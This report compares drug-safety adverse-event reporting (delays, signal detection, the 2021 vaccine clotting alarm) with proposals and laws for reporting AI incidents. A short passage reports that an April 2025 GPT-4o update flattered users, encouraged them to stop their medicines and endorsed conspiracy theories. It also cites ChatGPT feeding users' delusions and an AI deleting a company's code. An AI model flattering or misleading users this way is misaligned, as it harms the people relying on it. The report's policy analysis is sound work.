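Software can shorten the stages after someone decides to report. Phone apps such as VigiMobile remove the wait for someone to type up a paper report, and an electronic form can prompt a nurse for the start date and the patient's age while the chart is still open. Too many compulsory questions might discourage the nurse from reporting, so a sensible form would require only the four basic elements and make the other questions optional.

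Inside a company, an automatic alert could have flagged the semaglutide case that sat in a queue for seven weeks. Software could also compare call records with rejected cases to find patient identifiers that staff missed. Automation would not have prevented the rejection of the stroke case, because staff were following a written rule that was wrong, and a system using the same rule would have rejected such cases faster.

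Faster intake also creates work later on. EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2025 and recoded medicine names in more than 66,000 reports. If a country's regulator reviews every case before uploading it, as Zimbabwe's does, instant data entry moves the backlog to the reviewers unless the country hires more of them or uploads reports before review.

Drug companies and UMC can do little to shorten the largest delay. If companies had passed on every telithromycin report instantly instead of taking the full 15 days, the median delay would have fallen from 327.5 days to about 312. To shorten the rest, software would have to search health records for liver failure among people who had recently taken the antibiotic, without waiting for a doctor to suspect a link. Drug companies and UMC don't normally have access to those records.

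## How soon reports reveal a danger: look-back studies and emergencies

Late and incomplete reports can still be useful if enough of them accumulate before anyone recognises the danger in another way. To test this, researchers take reactions that regulators have since accepted as side effects and use the old reports to work out when a statistical check would first have flagged each one.

### Warnings that could have come earlier

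Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues tried this with EudraVigilance in the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). They took 191 medicines whose official product information had gained 532 adverse reactions between September 2003 and March 2007, and picked out the 405 that were medically important. Their check, like UMC's information component, flags a drug and a reaction that appear together in more reports than expected.

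The check would have flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before regulators raised them. It would have flagged 79 later than regulators did, and would not have flagged the other 109 during the study period. If 100,000 people a year take a medicine that seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, about 25 people are seriously harmed in 2.45 years.

The check also raised 1,561 alerts that somebody would have had to evaluate, or 7.2 for every reaction it caught early. When the researchers reviewed the 188 reactions it caught late or missed, they found a clear explanation for only 111.

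The study's design probably makes the statistics look better than they would have been in practice. The researchers started from a list of reactions that regulators had already accepted. An assessor in 2004 had no such list and would have had trouble telling an alert about a real danger from the other alerts. The study also compares the date of an alert with the date regulators raised the problem, but after an alert someone still has to read the cases and find them convincing. The real gain would therefore have been less than 2.45 years. The researchers recommend using the statistics alongside older methods.

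American data on three well-known dangers are less encouraging. Hashiguchi and colleagues measured reporting delays for six drugs and also calculated when each reaction would first have stood out in FDA's database by any of three statistical measures. These are the results for the three reactions that were missing from the label at launch.

| Drug and reaction | Launch | First FDA warning | First statistical signal |
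|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | October–December 2005 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | October–December 2007 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January–March 2008 |

FDA would have had a few months' notice at most from the statistics. For exenatide it would have had none, and the warning may have prompted some of the reports that later made pancreatitis stand out. The researchers estimate that pancreatitis would have stood out within five months of exenatide's launch if every slow report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because some doctors may have thought to report an old case only after the publicity.

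Evidence on three drugs can't outweigh evidence on 405 reactions, but the EudraVigilance result may not hold for other databases. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison in which the performance of detection methods varied greatly between databases and no method was consistently best. The methods also became less precise the longer a drug had been on the market. The EudraVigilance study is therefore only indirect evidence about VigiBase.

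### From a first report to a withdrawal

An early warning protects patients only if someone acts on it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined medicines that companies or regulators took off the market between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the medicines it was 15 years or more. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years.

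Reports of individual cases were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals, so suspicions alone have often been enough to end a medicine's sale. This has become less common, and of the 26 withdrawn medicines launched from 2000 onwards, nine were withdrawn on the basis of case reports.

Medicines whose harms were first reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after that report. Faster reporting therefore doesn't guarantee faster action. A regulator may want a proper study first, or may be weighing the harm against the needs of patients who have no alternative.

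The "first reports" in this review are articles in the medical literature, so the six-year figure does not measure how well any database works. Hindsight also affects the figures, because the sample contains only medicines that were eventually withdrawn. A report that now looks like a missed warning may have resembled hundreds of others that turned out not to indicate a danger. The delay is shorter for newer medicines partly because of the method, since a drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within about nine years.

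Medicines withdrawn in one country often stay on sale in others. Of the 462 medicines, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier review by the same researchers, examined 95 medicines linked to deaths and found that 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. Regulators in the countries where they stayed on sale could have known about the deaths, so a shared database would not necessarily have changed their decisions.

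Doctors had stopped using the antibody treatments for COVID-19 before anyone finished examining the reports on them. VigiBase received 15,250 reports on these drugs between February 2020 and December 2023, not counting duplicates. Researchers who reviewed the reports found 83 pairings of a drug and a reaction that stood out, and 56 of those reactions were missing from the product information. One was heart attacks after the combination tixagevimab/cilgavimab.

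The heart attack finding rests on six reports. The researchers had screened thousands of pairings, so some would stand out by chance, and COVID-19 can itself damage the heart. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) uses examples from VigiBase to show how simple readings of such figures lead to wrong conclusions. Normally a larger study of patients' records would settle the question, but few people will pay for one on drugs that nobody prescribes.

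### What EMA's screening found in 2025

Look-back studies begin with known answers. EMA's results for 2025 show what a year of screening produces when nobody knows the answers in advance.

| What happened to each potential signal | Number |
|---|---|
| EMA closed it | 894 |
| EMA kept it under watch or was still reviewing it | 274 |
| It went to the safety committee | 33 |
| Total | 1,201 |

About one potential signal in 36 reached the committee. Member states contributed another 27, for a total of 60. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended new label text for 26 of the 60, and these signals ranged from eyelash growth with a cancer drug to a rare brain infection after certain cell therapies. It considered routine monitoring enough for 12, was still reviewing 21, and referred one, about a chikungunya vaccine and elderly patients, for a full review of the product.

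A low yield is acceptable, since most reviews presumably end quickly and the purpose is to avoid missing the few that matter. EMA relies heavily on reports, as 85% of the 60 confirmed signals included EudraVigilance data among the evidence. These figures don't measure how many dangers EMA missed.

EudraVigilance screening was also the source of 68% of the potential signals. The scientific literature supplied 27%, and regulators elsewhere and UMC together supplied about 4%, or roughly 50. A regulator with a large database of its own therefore gets few first warnings from the international level. International warnings probably matter more to a country like Malawi, whose own reports are too few to show a pattern.

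From February 2018 to December 2025, companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances under a pilot and sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators judged 13 of them valid and confirmed only one. The EU has since ended the pilot and dropped the duty to send such notifications.

Companies have little reason to look hard for problems with their own products, but that may not be the main explanation, because EMA and the member states were screening the same data and would often have noticed a pattern first. A company could also raise a concern elsewhere, such as in a periodic report, and the 61 would not include it. Companies mainly supplied the reports that regulators screened, about 1.5 million in 2025 alone.

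### The clotting disorder of March 2021

Regulators moved much faster in the spring of 2021, when a few people developed unusual blood clots after receiving the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The clots often formed in the veins that drain the brain, and the patients also had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Doctors later named the condition thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome.

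The vaccine's trials were unlikely to find something so rare, as Prieto-Alhambra, Jodicke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Covid-19 vaccines*, an expert report for the UK's public inquiry.

To prepare for unexpected side effects, EMA screened reports on the new vaccines every week instead of every two weeks, and encouraged senders to report fatal or life-threatening cases before the 15-day deadline, according to *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Durand, Dogné and colleagues, 2023). Staff read reports of certain listed conditions almost as soon as they arrived. EMA had also commissioned estimates of how often each condition occurs without vaccination, known as background rates. The first set was ready in mid-December 2020, but it did not cover this syndrome because nobody had described it yet.

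The EU approved the vaccine on 29 January 2021. Norway began using it in the second week of February, mainly for health workers under 65. Doctors there saw five severe cases of clots in the brain's veins within two weeks, and a sixth patient with clots in the abdomen, according to *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*. All six patients had been healthy.

On Sunday 7 March, Austria's medicines agency alerted the other EU regulators to unusual clotting cases, one of them fatal, and suspended one batch of the vaccine. By 9 March, EMA's safety committee and biological medicines specialists had made a first assessment. They thought a faulty batch was unlikely and began a wider review.

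The first published figures were reassuring. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* recounts that by 10 March EMA knew of 30 people with clots among about 5 million recipients, and that EMA stated this was "no higher than the number seen in the general population". Norway nevertheless stopped using the vaccine on 11 March, after giving 132,488 first doses. Several other countries suspended it from the same day, and more followed.

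By 16 March about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. *Relationship between blood clots and COVID-19 vaccines* reports that EMA had by then counted 18 people with clots in the brain's veins and seven with clots in many vessels at once. Most countries resumed vaccination after about a week, though the Scandinavian countries did not.

EMA had updated the product information and warned doctors and the public by 24 March, 17 days after Austria's alert. On 29 March the agency convened outside experts in blood, brain and immune disorders, and from then on regulators considered a causal link to the vaccine plausible. The UK's regulator and vaccine advisers announced "a possible link" on 7 April, according to *Association of cerebral venous thrombosis with recent COVID-19 vaccination*. By 18 May, two countries in the European Economic Area had stopped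 using the vaccine and 15 had restricted it to older people.

### Who carried the warning

Hospital doctors and national regulators raised the alarm, and the pooled databases helped to explain it afterwards. Norway's figures show how a few doctors could spot something that a count across Europe did not reveal. If one or two people in 100,000 have a clot in the brain's veins in an ordinary year, a group of 132,488 should have one to three cases in twelve months, but the Norwegians saw five in two weeks.

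Norway's five cases in 132,488 is about one in 26,500, some forty times the rate in EMA's figures, which were 18 cases in 20 million, or about one in 1.1 million. Chance and late reports from other countries may explain part of the gap. Norway had also vaccinated mostly working-age people, who later proved to be at higher risk, and the five patients were health workers whose colleagues knew what to report.

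The early reassurance was accurate, but it was based on EMA's count of clots of every kind, which are common, and the danger was a rare combination. When EMA's analysts looked separately at clots in the brain's veins, using data up to 22 March, they found more than expected, especially in younger people. The total number of clots was still lower than expected, except among younger people.

Finding the cases also took a lot of work. For *Analysis of Thrombotic Adverse Reactions of COVID-19 AstraZeneca Vaccine*, Tobaiqy, Elkout and MacLure (2021) had 54,571 adverse reaction reports to work through from 17 February to 12 March. MedDRA had no term for the syndrome, so EMA searched for reports that listed both a clot and a low platelet count. Durand and colleagues say that up to 30 or 40% of these reports were not true cases. The search also missed patients whose low platelet count appeared only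 in the narrative or the test results.

Hospital laboratories found antibodies that offered a mechanism for the clotting and gave doctors a way to test new patients, neither of which a count of reports could provide. *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* describes three sets of patients from Germany, Austria, Norway and the United Kingdom, whose blood contained these antibodies against a protein that platelets release.

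VigiBase seems to have had no part in the first alarm. WHO's vaccine safety advisers reviewed its data, along with European, British and Indian reports, before issuing a statement on 19 March, but the pauses had already begun. Researchers later used VigiBase, for example in *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, to check whether these clots were reported unusually often for the AstraZeneca vaccine and for the mRNA vaccines. It was useful for confirmation and as a source for countries with few reports of their own.

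The countries that paused the vaccine in March had weak evidence for doing so. On the scale that Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues use, case reports are very low-quality evidence and statistical analyses of spontaneous reports are low-quality. *Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events*, which used data from Norway, Finland and Denmark, later supported the suspicion. It found higher rates of both clots in the brain's veins and low platelet counts after this vaccine.

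Acting early also damaged confidence in the vaccine. In a YouGov poll of about 8,000 people between 12 and 18 March, more respondents in France, Germany, Spain and Italy considered the vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier surveys. Critics of the pauses had feared this, during an epidemic that was killing far more people than the clots. The chair of the UK inquiry has viewed Britain's handling of such problems favourably. Boucher, in *Covid-19 inquiry latest*, quotes her as citing "the taking of prompt action when any problem was identified".

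### The faster channels

Medicine also has formal shortcuts for cases in which 15 days is too long. The first three below are European.

| Channel | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging safety issue | A company tells EMA and the national authorities about a problem that may need prompt action | 3 working days after the company decides that the problem qualifies |
| Urgent safety restriction | A company restricts the use of its own product at once and informs the regulators | The restriction stands unless they object within 24 hours; a formal application follows within 15 days |
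| National suspension | A member state suspends a medicine on its own territory and tells EMA, the European Commission and the other states | The next working day |
| WHO medical product alert | WHO warns all countries about a contaminated or falsified product | No fixed limit |

Suppose the maker of the gout tablet learns on a Monday that patients in a new trial are dying of liver failure at three times the expected rate. If it decides the same day that this is an emerging safety issue, it must tell regulators by Thursday. It can immediately tell doctors to stop giving the tablet to anyone with liver disease, and complete the paperwork afterwards.

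The three-day limit comes from EMA's guidance on signal management, which the agency planned to revise in 2026. It is harder to enforce than day 0, which an inspector can check in phone records, because the three days begin when the company concludes that the problem is urgent. A company can delay that conclusion by continuing to investigate.

A national suspension doesn't depend on the company. In the Netherlands, for instance, a separate centre called Lareb collects the reports and passes signals to the medicines regulator. The regulator can then act alone or refer the matter to EMA's committee, according to *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness*.

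Case reports work badly when the fault is in particular bottles of a medicine rather than in the medicine itself. WHO's alerts deal with this danger. In 2022 children in The Gambia were dying of kidney failure. A kidney specialist at the country's teaching hospital warned the health ministry on 26 July, according to the American investigators who later helped with the inquiry. WHO learned of the suspect products in September, and on 5 October it issued an alert about four syrups from an Indian manufacturer, in which laboratory tests had found toxic industrial solvents. By then WHO was linking the syrups to 66 deaths.

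The alert came 71 days after the doctor's warning. WHO can publish an alert to every country in a day, but that doesn't shorten the time needed beforehand for somebody to suspect the syrups, collect the bottles and get them to a laboratory abroad.

### Whether the speed came from leaving the routine chain

The clotting case suggests that regulators acted quickly because they did not wait for the reporting chain, which ends with VigiBase. Austria's agency wrote directly to its counterparts, and Norway acted on what its own hospitals had seen. A serious case reported to a national authority on 7 March could legally have reached EudraVigilance as late as 22 March, eleven days after Norway stopped vaccinating.

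But the people who took the shortcut worked for the routine system. Austria's agency presumably learned of its patients through ordinary reports from clinicians, so the information bypassed the usual steps only after it had entered the system. EMA's committee could give a first opinion within two days because it already met regularly and had members in every country who knew one another. The pooled reports then showed that younger people faced the higher risk, which no single hospital could have shown. Many countries based their age limits on that finding.

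The background rates came from health records, through a project that EMA launched in April 2020, eight months before the first vaccine. Defenders of routine reporting sometimes wrongly credit it with these rates, which did not come from case reports. The rates available in March 2021 still did not match the new syndrome well, so analysts had to use figures from Tuscany and Spain for related conditions, such as clots in the brain's veins with or without a low platelet count.

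The second alarm of 2021 was much easier to assess because the condition was already familiar. Early that year Israel noticed inflammation of the heart muscle in young men, mostly after a second dose of the Pfizer vaccine. The condition was on EMA's watch list, with an agreed definition and known background rates. By May, EudraVigilance held 145 European cases. EMA could check them against the definition, which 66 met, and compare them with the number expected by age and sex. There was a clear excess in men aged 18 to 24. Large studies in France and the Nordic countries later estimated 0.26 to 0.57 extra cases per 10,000 young people after a second Pfizer dose, and 1.3 to 1.9 per 10,000 for the Moderna vaccine.

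Conditions were also unusually favorable for detecting both harms. Millions of people received the same few products within weeks, doctors and journalists were watching for trouble, and the harm appeared within days or weeks of an injection with a recorded date. None of these conditions applied to telithromycin when it went on sale in 2004, and FDA's warning about it took 21 months.

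## Arguments for and against copying the system for AI

Several groups of researchers want AI companies to report harm much as drug companies do. They argue that because reporting has helped regulators learn about dangerous drugs, aircraft and software, it should also help them learn about dangerous AI. Nearly all their evidence comes from other industries, and a scheme that works in one industry can fail in another.

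A reporting system that works in one industry may attract few participants when copied to another. US aviation staff can report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, so reports don't go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish the people who send them. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Some companies later pulled out because they thought it ineffective.

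### The case for reporting

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a company building AI may discover a new danger long before any official does. They suggest compulsory and voluntary reporting of "adverse events", a medical term they borrow for AI incidents. Regulators could then see which harms are growing and write rules for those instead of for imagined ones.

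*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after the state's governor asked for expert advice in 2024, claims four benefits for adverse event reporting. Regulators would hear about harms that nobody had thought to look for. Companies would fix faults before they caused expensive accidents. Information would reach the right agencies and firms sooner. The system would also be fairly cheap, because a company has to report only when something goes wrong.

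The claim about cost is the weakest of the four. The same report cites an estimate that running compulsory cyberattack reporting will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although the benefits are expected to be far greater. Sending drug reports also takes little work compared with reading them, since EMA reviews dozens of potential signals for each one that reaches its safety committee.

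Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria can make serious reports hard to find. But a narrow list could exclude unforeseen harms, which are the main reason for having the system. Drug law avoids this problem by specifying how severe an outcome must be, but not its cause, so a company must report liver failure even if nobody predicted it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a similar approach, defining incidents by harm to life, property or finances.

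*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, has the most detailed design. It compares 11 reporting systems, four of them for drugs, vaccines or medical devices. Under its plan, AI developers would have to report a few kinds of severe event, and users could report anything else voluntarily. A company that reported promptly would have some protection from punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent. Reports would go through existing systems where possible. For example, if a hospital's AI tool ranked a woman with a heart attack as a minor case, the report would go to the FDA rather than a new AI agency.

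These three works agree closely, but they aren't independent, because Lindsey Gailmard and Daniel Ho of Stanford contributed to all of them. Gailmard and Ho also wrote a policy brief with Drew Spence, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), which offers social media as a warning. Platforms had no duty to monitor and report harms systematically, so policymakers learned little about those harms until there was a crisis.

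### Who actually wants to copy the drug system

Most of these sources cite drug reporting as one precedent among many. Guha and colleagues list the FDA beside the agencies for cybersecurity, consumer products, aviation and workplace safety. Gailmard and colleagues consider cybersecurity especially relevant. When the nonprofit The Future Society proposed a national AI incident database, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) compared it to the tracking of aviation incidents and medical-device failures. Wei and Heim examined nine industries, including nuclear power and dams, and found that people who propose voluntary AI reporting more often want to copy the FAA's system than the FDA's.

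*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system closer to the medical one. Ordinary users would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, and analysts would look for patterns in the pooled reports. The working example is VAERS, the US database of reactions to vaccines, where a reaction attracts attention when people report it unusually often. The paper contrasts VAERS with the US consumer finance bureau's complaints database, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted.

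Writers on health care model their proposals most closely on the drug system. They use *algorithmovigilance*, a term Embi proposed in 2021, for monitoring the harms of medical algorithms. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) goes through drug safety practices and suggests an AI equivalent for each.

| Practice for drugs | Proposed equivalent for AI in health care |
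|---|---|
| Safety studies after approval | Tests on data from other hospitals and later dates |
| Case reports | Reports that include the system's version, its hardware and software, and the events before the error |
| MedDRA and a standard message format | Shared terms for describing data and models |
| Stopping the drug, or giving it again, to test the cause | Reproducing the error, then testing each component's part in it |
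| Product information that lists side effects | A document that lists known adverse events by seriousness and frequency |

According to *ClinGuard* (2026), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI include voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events in their guidance on responsible use. *ClinGuard* describes software that checks an AI system's proposals and can produce a report whenever it blocks a dangerous one. Such reports would record near misses without a nurse having to fill in a form.

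### An international level

Nobody appears to have proposed an AI version of VigiBase, in which national bodies would pass individual reports to one centre that searches them all. The closest proposal is a United Nations advisory group's 2023 call for a global AI incident reporting system, which Wei and Heim mention. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) is about a shared format, so it is closer to E2B than to VigiBase. Another precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's three reporting systems, which cover nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

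One likely reason for the gap is that few countries have national reports to pool, whereas the first members of the WHO programme did.

Pooling reports from different countries might also add less for AI than for drugs, because a company that runs a chatbot can search its own records of conversations from every country. An international body would be more useful for comparing companies, since no firm can see its rivals' records. It would also help countries with no large AI company, whose regulators might otherwise learn about a fault from the news.

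### Models change and drugs do not

Unlike a gout tablet, which contains the same substance every year, a chatbot can change overnight and keep its name. Old reports may then describe a system that no longer exists.

Frequent updates also make patterns harder to detect. Suppose a database holds 24 reports of some harm from a chatbot, when 4.8 would be expected by chance. On UMC's measure, the lower end of the plausible range is about 1.6, which is a clear excess. If those reports are spread evenly over eight versions, each version has 3 reports against an expected 0.6. The lower end for each version is then about −0.4, so no version shows a clear excess.

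Balendran and colleagues would include the AI system's version in every report. Analysts could then pool reports on similar versions, much as they pool different brands of one drug, and separate them when an update seems to matter. The date of an update also helps, because a jump in complaints the next day suggests that the update caused it. Deciding which versions are similar is difficult. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* warns that a change that looks minor in the code may alter the clinical risk.

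The problem is smaller for medical devices. Balendran and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulators mainly approved "locked" systems, which don't keep learning after approval.

### One fault can reach every user

Side effects usually appear one by one, because patients take a drug at different times and their bodies respond differently. But a faulty AI update can affect everyone who uses the system that day.

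In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. Dai and colleagues write that it encouraged people to stop taking their medicines and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread on Twitter. The closest equivalent in medicine is a contaminated batch, like the syrups in The Gambia.

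But a fault that all users share is easier to confirm and undo. One good report may be enough if engineers can reproduce the fault, so they have less need to wait for 25 cases. The company can then restore the old version for all its users, whereas health workers have to collect poisoned syrup bottle by bottle.

Public complaints about GPT-4o's flattery worked partly because the flattery was funny or shocking enough to share. Dai and colleagues compare this case with accounts, mostly on Reddit, of ChatGPT feeding users' spiritual delusions over several weeks, which brought no comparable response, though that problem was probably also harder to fix. A formal reporting channel would therefore help most with faults that affect few people or are too dull to share. It would help least when the harm ends before anyone reads the reports.

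### Some harms have no patient

A drug report isn't valid without an identifiable patient, and many AI harms would not meet that requirement. Dai and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank whose algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. A single rejected applicant can't tell whether the algorithm discriminates, because only a comparison of many applicants would show it.

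An AI reporting system could fix this by counting events instead of patients, as aviation does. It could also include near misses, which are far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

Pooled reports could also reveal the bank's discrimination. If rejected applicants gave their race and a few financial details, analysts could look for a group that complained unusually often, even if no applicant had proof. As with drug databases, they would have to account for some groups being more likely to complain than others.

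Incident reporting works only if people notice that something may have gone wrong. A fake video of a politician might mislead a million voters who never find out, so none of them would report it. Changing the reporting form wouldn't help. A regulator would have to look for the harm directly, for example by running surveys or testing the systems that recommend videos.

### The cause may lie outside the model

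Wei and Heim's list of harms includes an AI system accidentally deleting all of a company's code. In a case like that, the model may have misread a clear instruction, the instruction may have been ambiguous, or somebody may have given the system an unnecessary permission to delete files. The firm that built the model, the firm that built the application and the customer might each be responsible for one of these causes.

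When a patient takes several medicines, drug assessors can find it hard to tell which one caused a reaction. AI incidents pose a similar problem because they can involve several components. An AI report could record the role of the model, the instructions, the connected tools and the settings, as the E2B reporting format does for each drug.

AI investigators also have an advantage, because they can safely try to reproduce an incident. No doctor would give the Portuguese woman the gout tablets again to see whether her liver failed a second time, but engineers can repeat the same instruction hundreds of times on a computer cut off from anything valuable, then change one component at a time. They need the exact instructions and settings, and the company must have kept the version of the model involved. They also need many runs, because a model can respond differently each time. Useful reports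 will often be sensitive, since the instructions may contain private or commercial information.

It is less clear who should send the report. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. People harmed by AI would probably also complain first to the firm whose application they were using, which may run on another company's model. The law would need to make that firm pass the complaint on.

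### A report can help an attacker

A report that explains how somebody got round a chatbot's safeguards gives criminals instructions for doing the same, whereas a report that a gout tablet damages the liver is of little use to them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such tricks often work on other companies' models too, so one report could expose products whose makers haven't heard of the problem. The danger may also last, because, as Wei and Heim note, AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than ordinary security flaws, which developers can patch.

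Software companies already have a procedure for disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the firms that can fix it, and the public hears later. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same procedure for AI. They would also let agencies keep reports confidential and share anonymised findings with other companies.

Confidentiality is much harder to keep internationally. VigiBase gives almost every country access to its pooled data, and few governments would send a working attack method to all the others. They might agree to share a summary, but it would leave out the exact instructions that an investigator in another country needs to find the cause.

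### AI companies have no licence to lose

Regulators' strongest threat against drug companies that fail to report safety problems is to take away their licence to sell the medicine. AI companies generally don't need a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) noted that any US firm could legally train an AI model of any size at the time. It proposed requiring government approval for the most powerful models before training and again before release, through a process based mainly on aircraft certification. Some governments have since passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, which the next section covers, but these laws don't create a licence that a regulator could take away.

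But reporting can work without licences. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because they deterred careless practices. Regulators also already have powers over some AI products. Gailmard and colleagues mention the agencies for medicines, road safety and consumer protection, which can order recalls or take other action against unsafe or deceptive technology.

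The study of data breaches also shows how companies can use a gap in the wording of a reporting law. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

Fear of punishment can discourage reporting. Wei and Heim found that, for this reason, few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish the people responsible. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, wrote in 2026 that progress on safety data was likely at an impasse unless companies' legal and engineering departments worked together better. AI law could partly address the fear of punishment by copying the US rule that a drug company's report is not necessarily an admission.

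None of these powers works well once a company has released a model for anyone to download. A regulator can fine the company, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Only the companies know how many people use a model

As with drugs, analysts cannot calculate a rate from a count of reports unless they also know how many people use the system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this problem for AI. AI companies publish little about how many users they have. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on openness, and the average score for information about their models' use and effects was 15%.

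With better data, analysts could calculate the rate of AI incidents, as they can for self-driving car crashes. Companies must report these crashes, and the distance driven measures how much the cars are used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Raaj and McGregor, 2026) uses self-driving cars as its main case study for that reason.

For chatbots, regulators could require companies to disclose user numbers in confidence, much as EU drug companies must report their sales figures.

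Unlike drug companies, AI companies can also measure some harms directly, because a chatbot company may have a record of the whole conversation. Anthropic, for example, built a system called Clio that groups conversations to find uses the company didn't expect. A company with such a tool could count how often its chatbot told people to stop taking their medicine, without waiting for complaints. This could remove much of the delay before a company learns of a harm, probably the longest delay in drug reporting.

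The records show the bad advice, but not whether the user followed it and fell ill. They are also private, and the company decides what to search for. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer has no records. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the websites that distribute such models could publish download counts.

### Which objections defeat the drug system as a model

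Most of these objections can be met by changing the forms, duties or powers, and only an objection that no such change could meet would be a reason to reject the system. Reports need extra fields to account for changing models and tangled causes, and companies must be required to disclose their user numbers, which are now secret. Since there is no licence to revoke, lawmakers need another penalty, such as fines, and must write the definitions carefully.

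The security objection is stronger. A national authority can keep a report confidential if it explains how to attack a system, but sharing such reports globally, as widely as those in VigiBase, looks unrealistic. An international body could still collect other reports, including those on most accidents in hospitals, banks and cars.

The model cannot catch harm that nobody notices, such as the fake video, because it depends on somebody sending a report. It also cannot stop harm that spreads to many people before enough reports have arrived to show a pattern. A company might still stop this second kind of harm by monitoring its own systems, but it would have to act before that pattern appeared.

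## What AI incident rules and databases show so far

The EU and three US states have passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, but these laws cover few companies and few kinds of harm. No agency appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. Most evidence about AI incidents therefore still comes from databases compiled from news stories.

### Who must report, and to whom

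| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if critical infrastructure fails | August 2026 in the original text |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
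| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI used in healthcare, transport and employment (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems, so companies may not have to report on them yet. The "systemic risk" category covers the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how their makers can comply with the Act, with reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the incident's severity. Under the code,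 companies also collect data on how their models behave after release, but neither the code nor the Act specifies how to analyse those data, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

California and New York define a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of companies do. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its own law that summer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Of the three laws, only California's is in force so far.

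California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's 72-hour period can also begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That is closer to day 0 in drug reporting, which depends on the information a company holds rather than on what it has concluded.

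All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These urgent reports go to the police or another suitable public safety authority, which does not have to be the office that collects ordinary reports.

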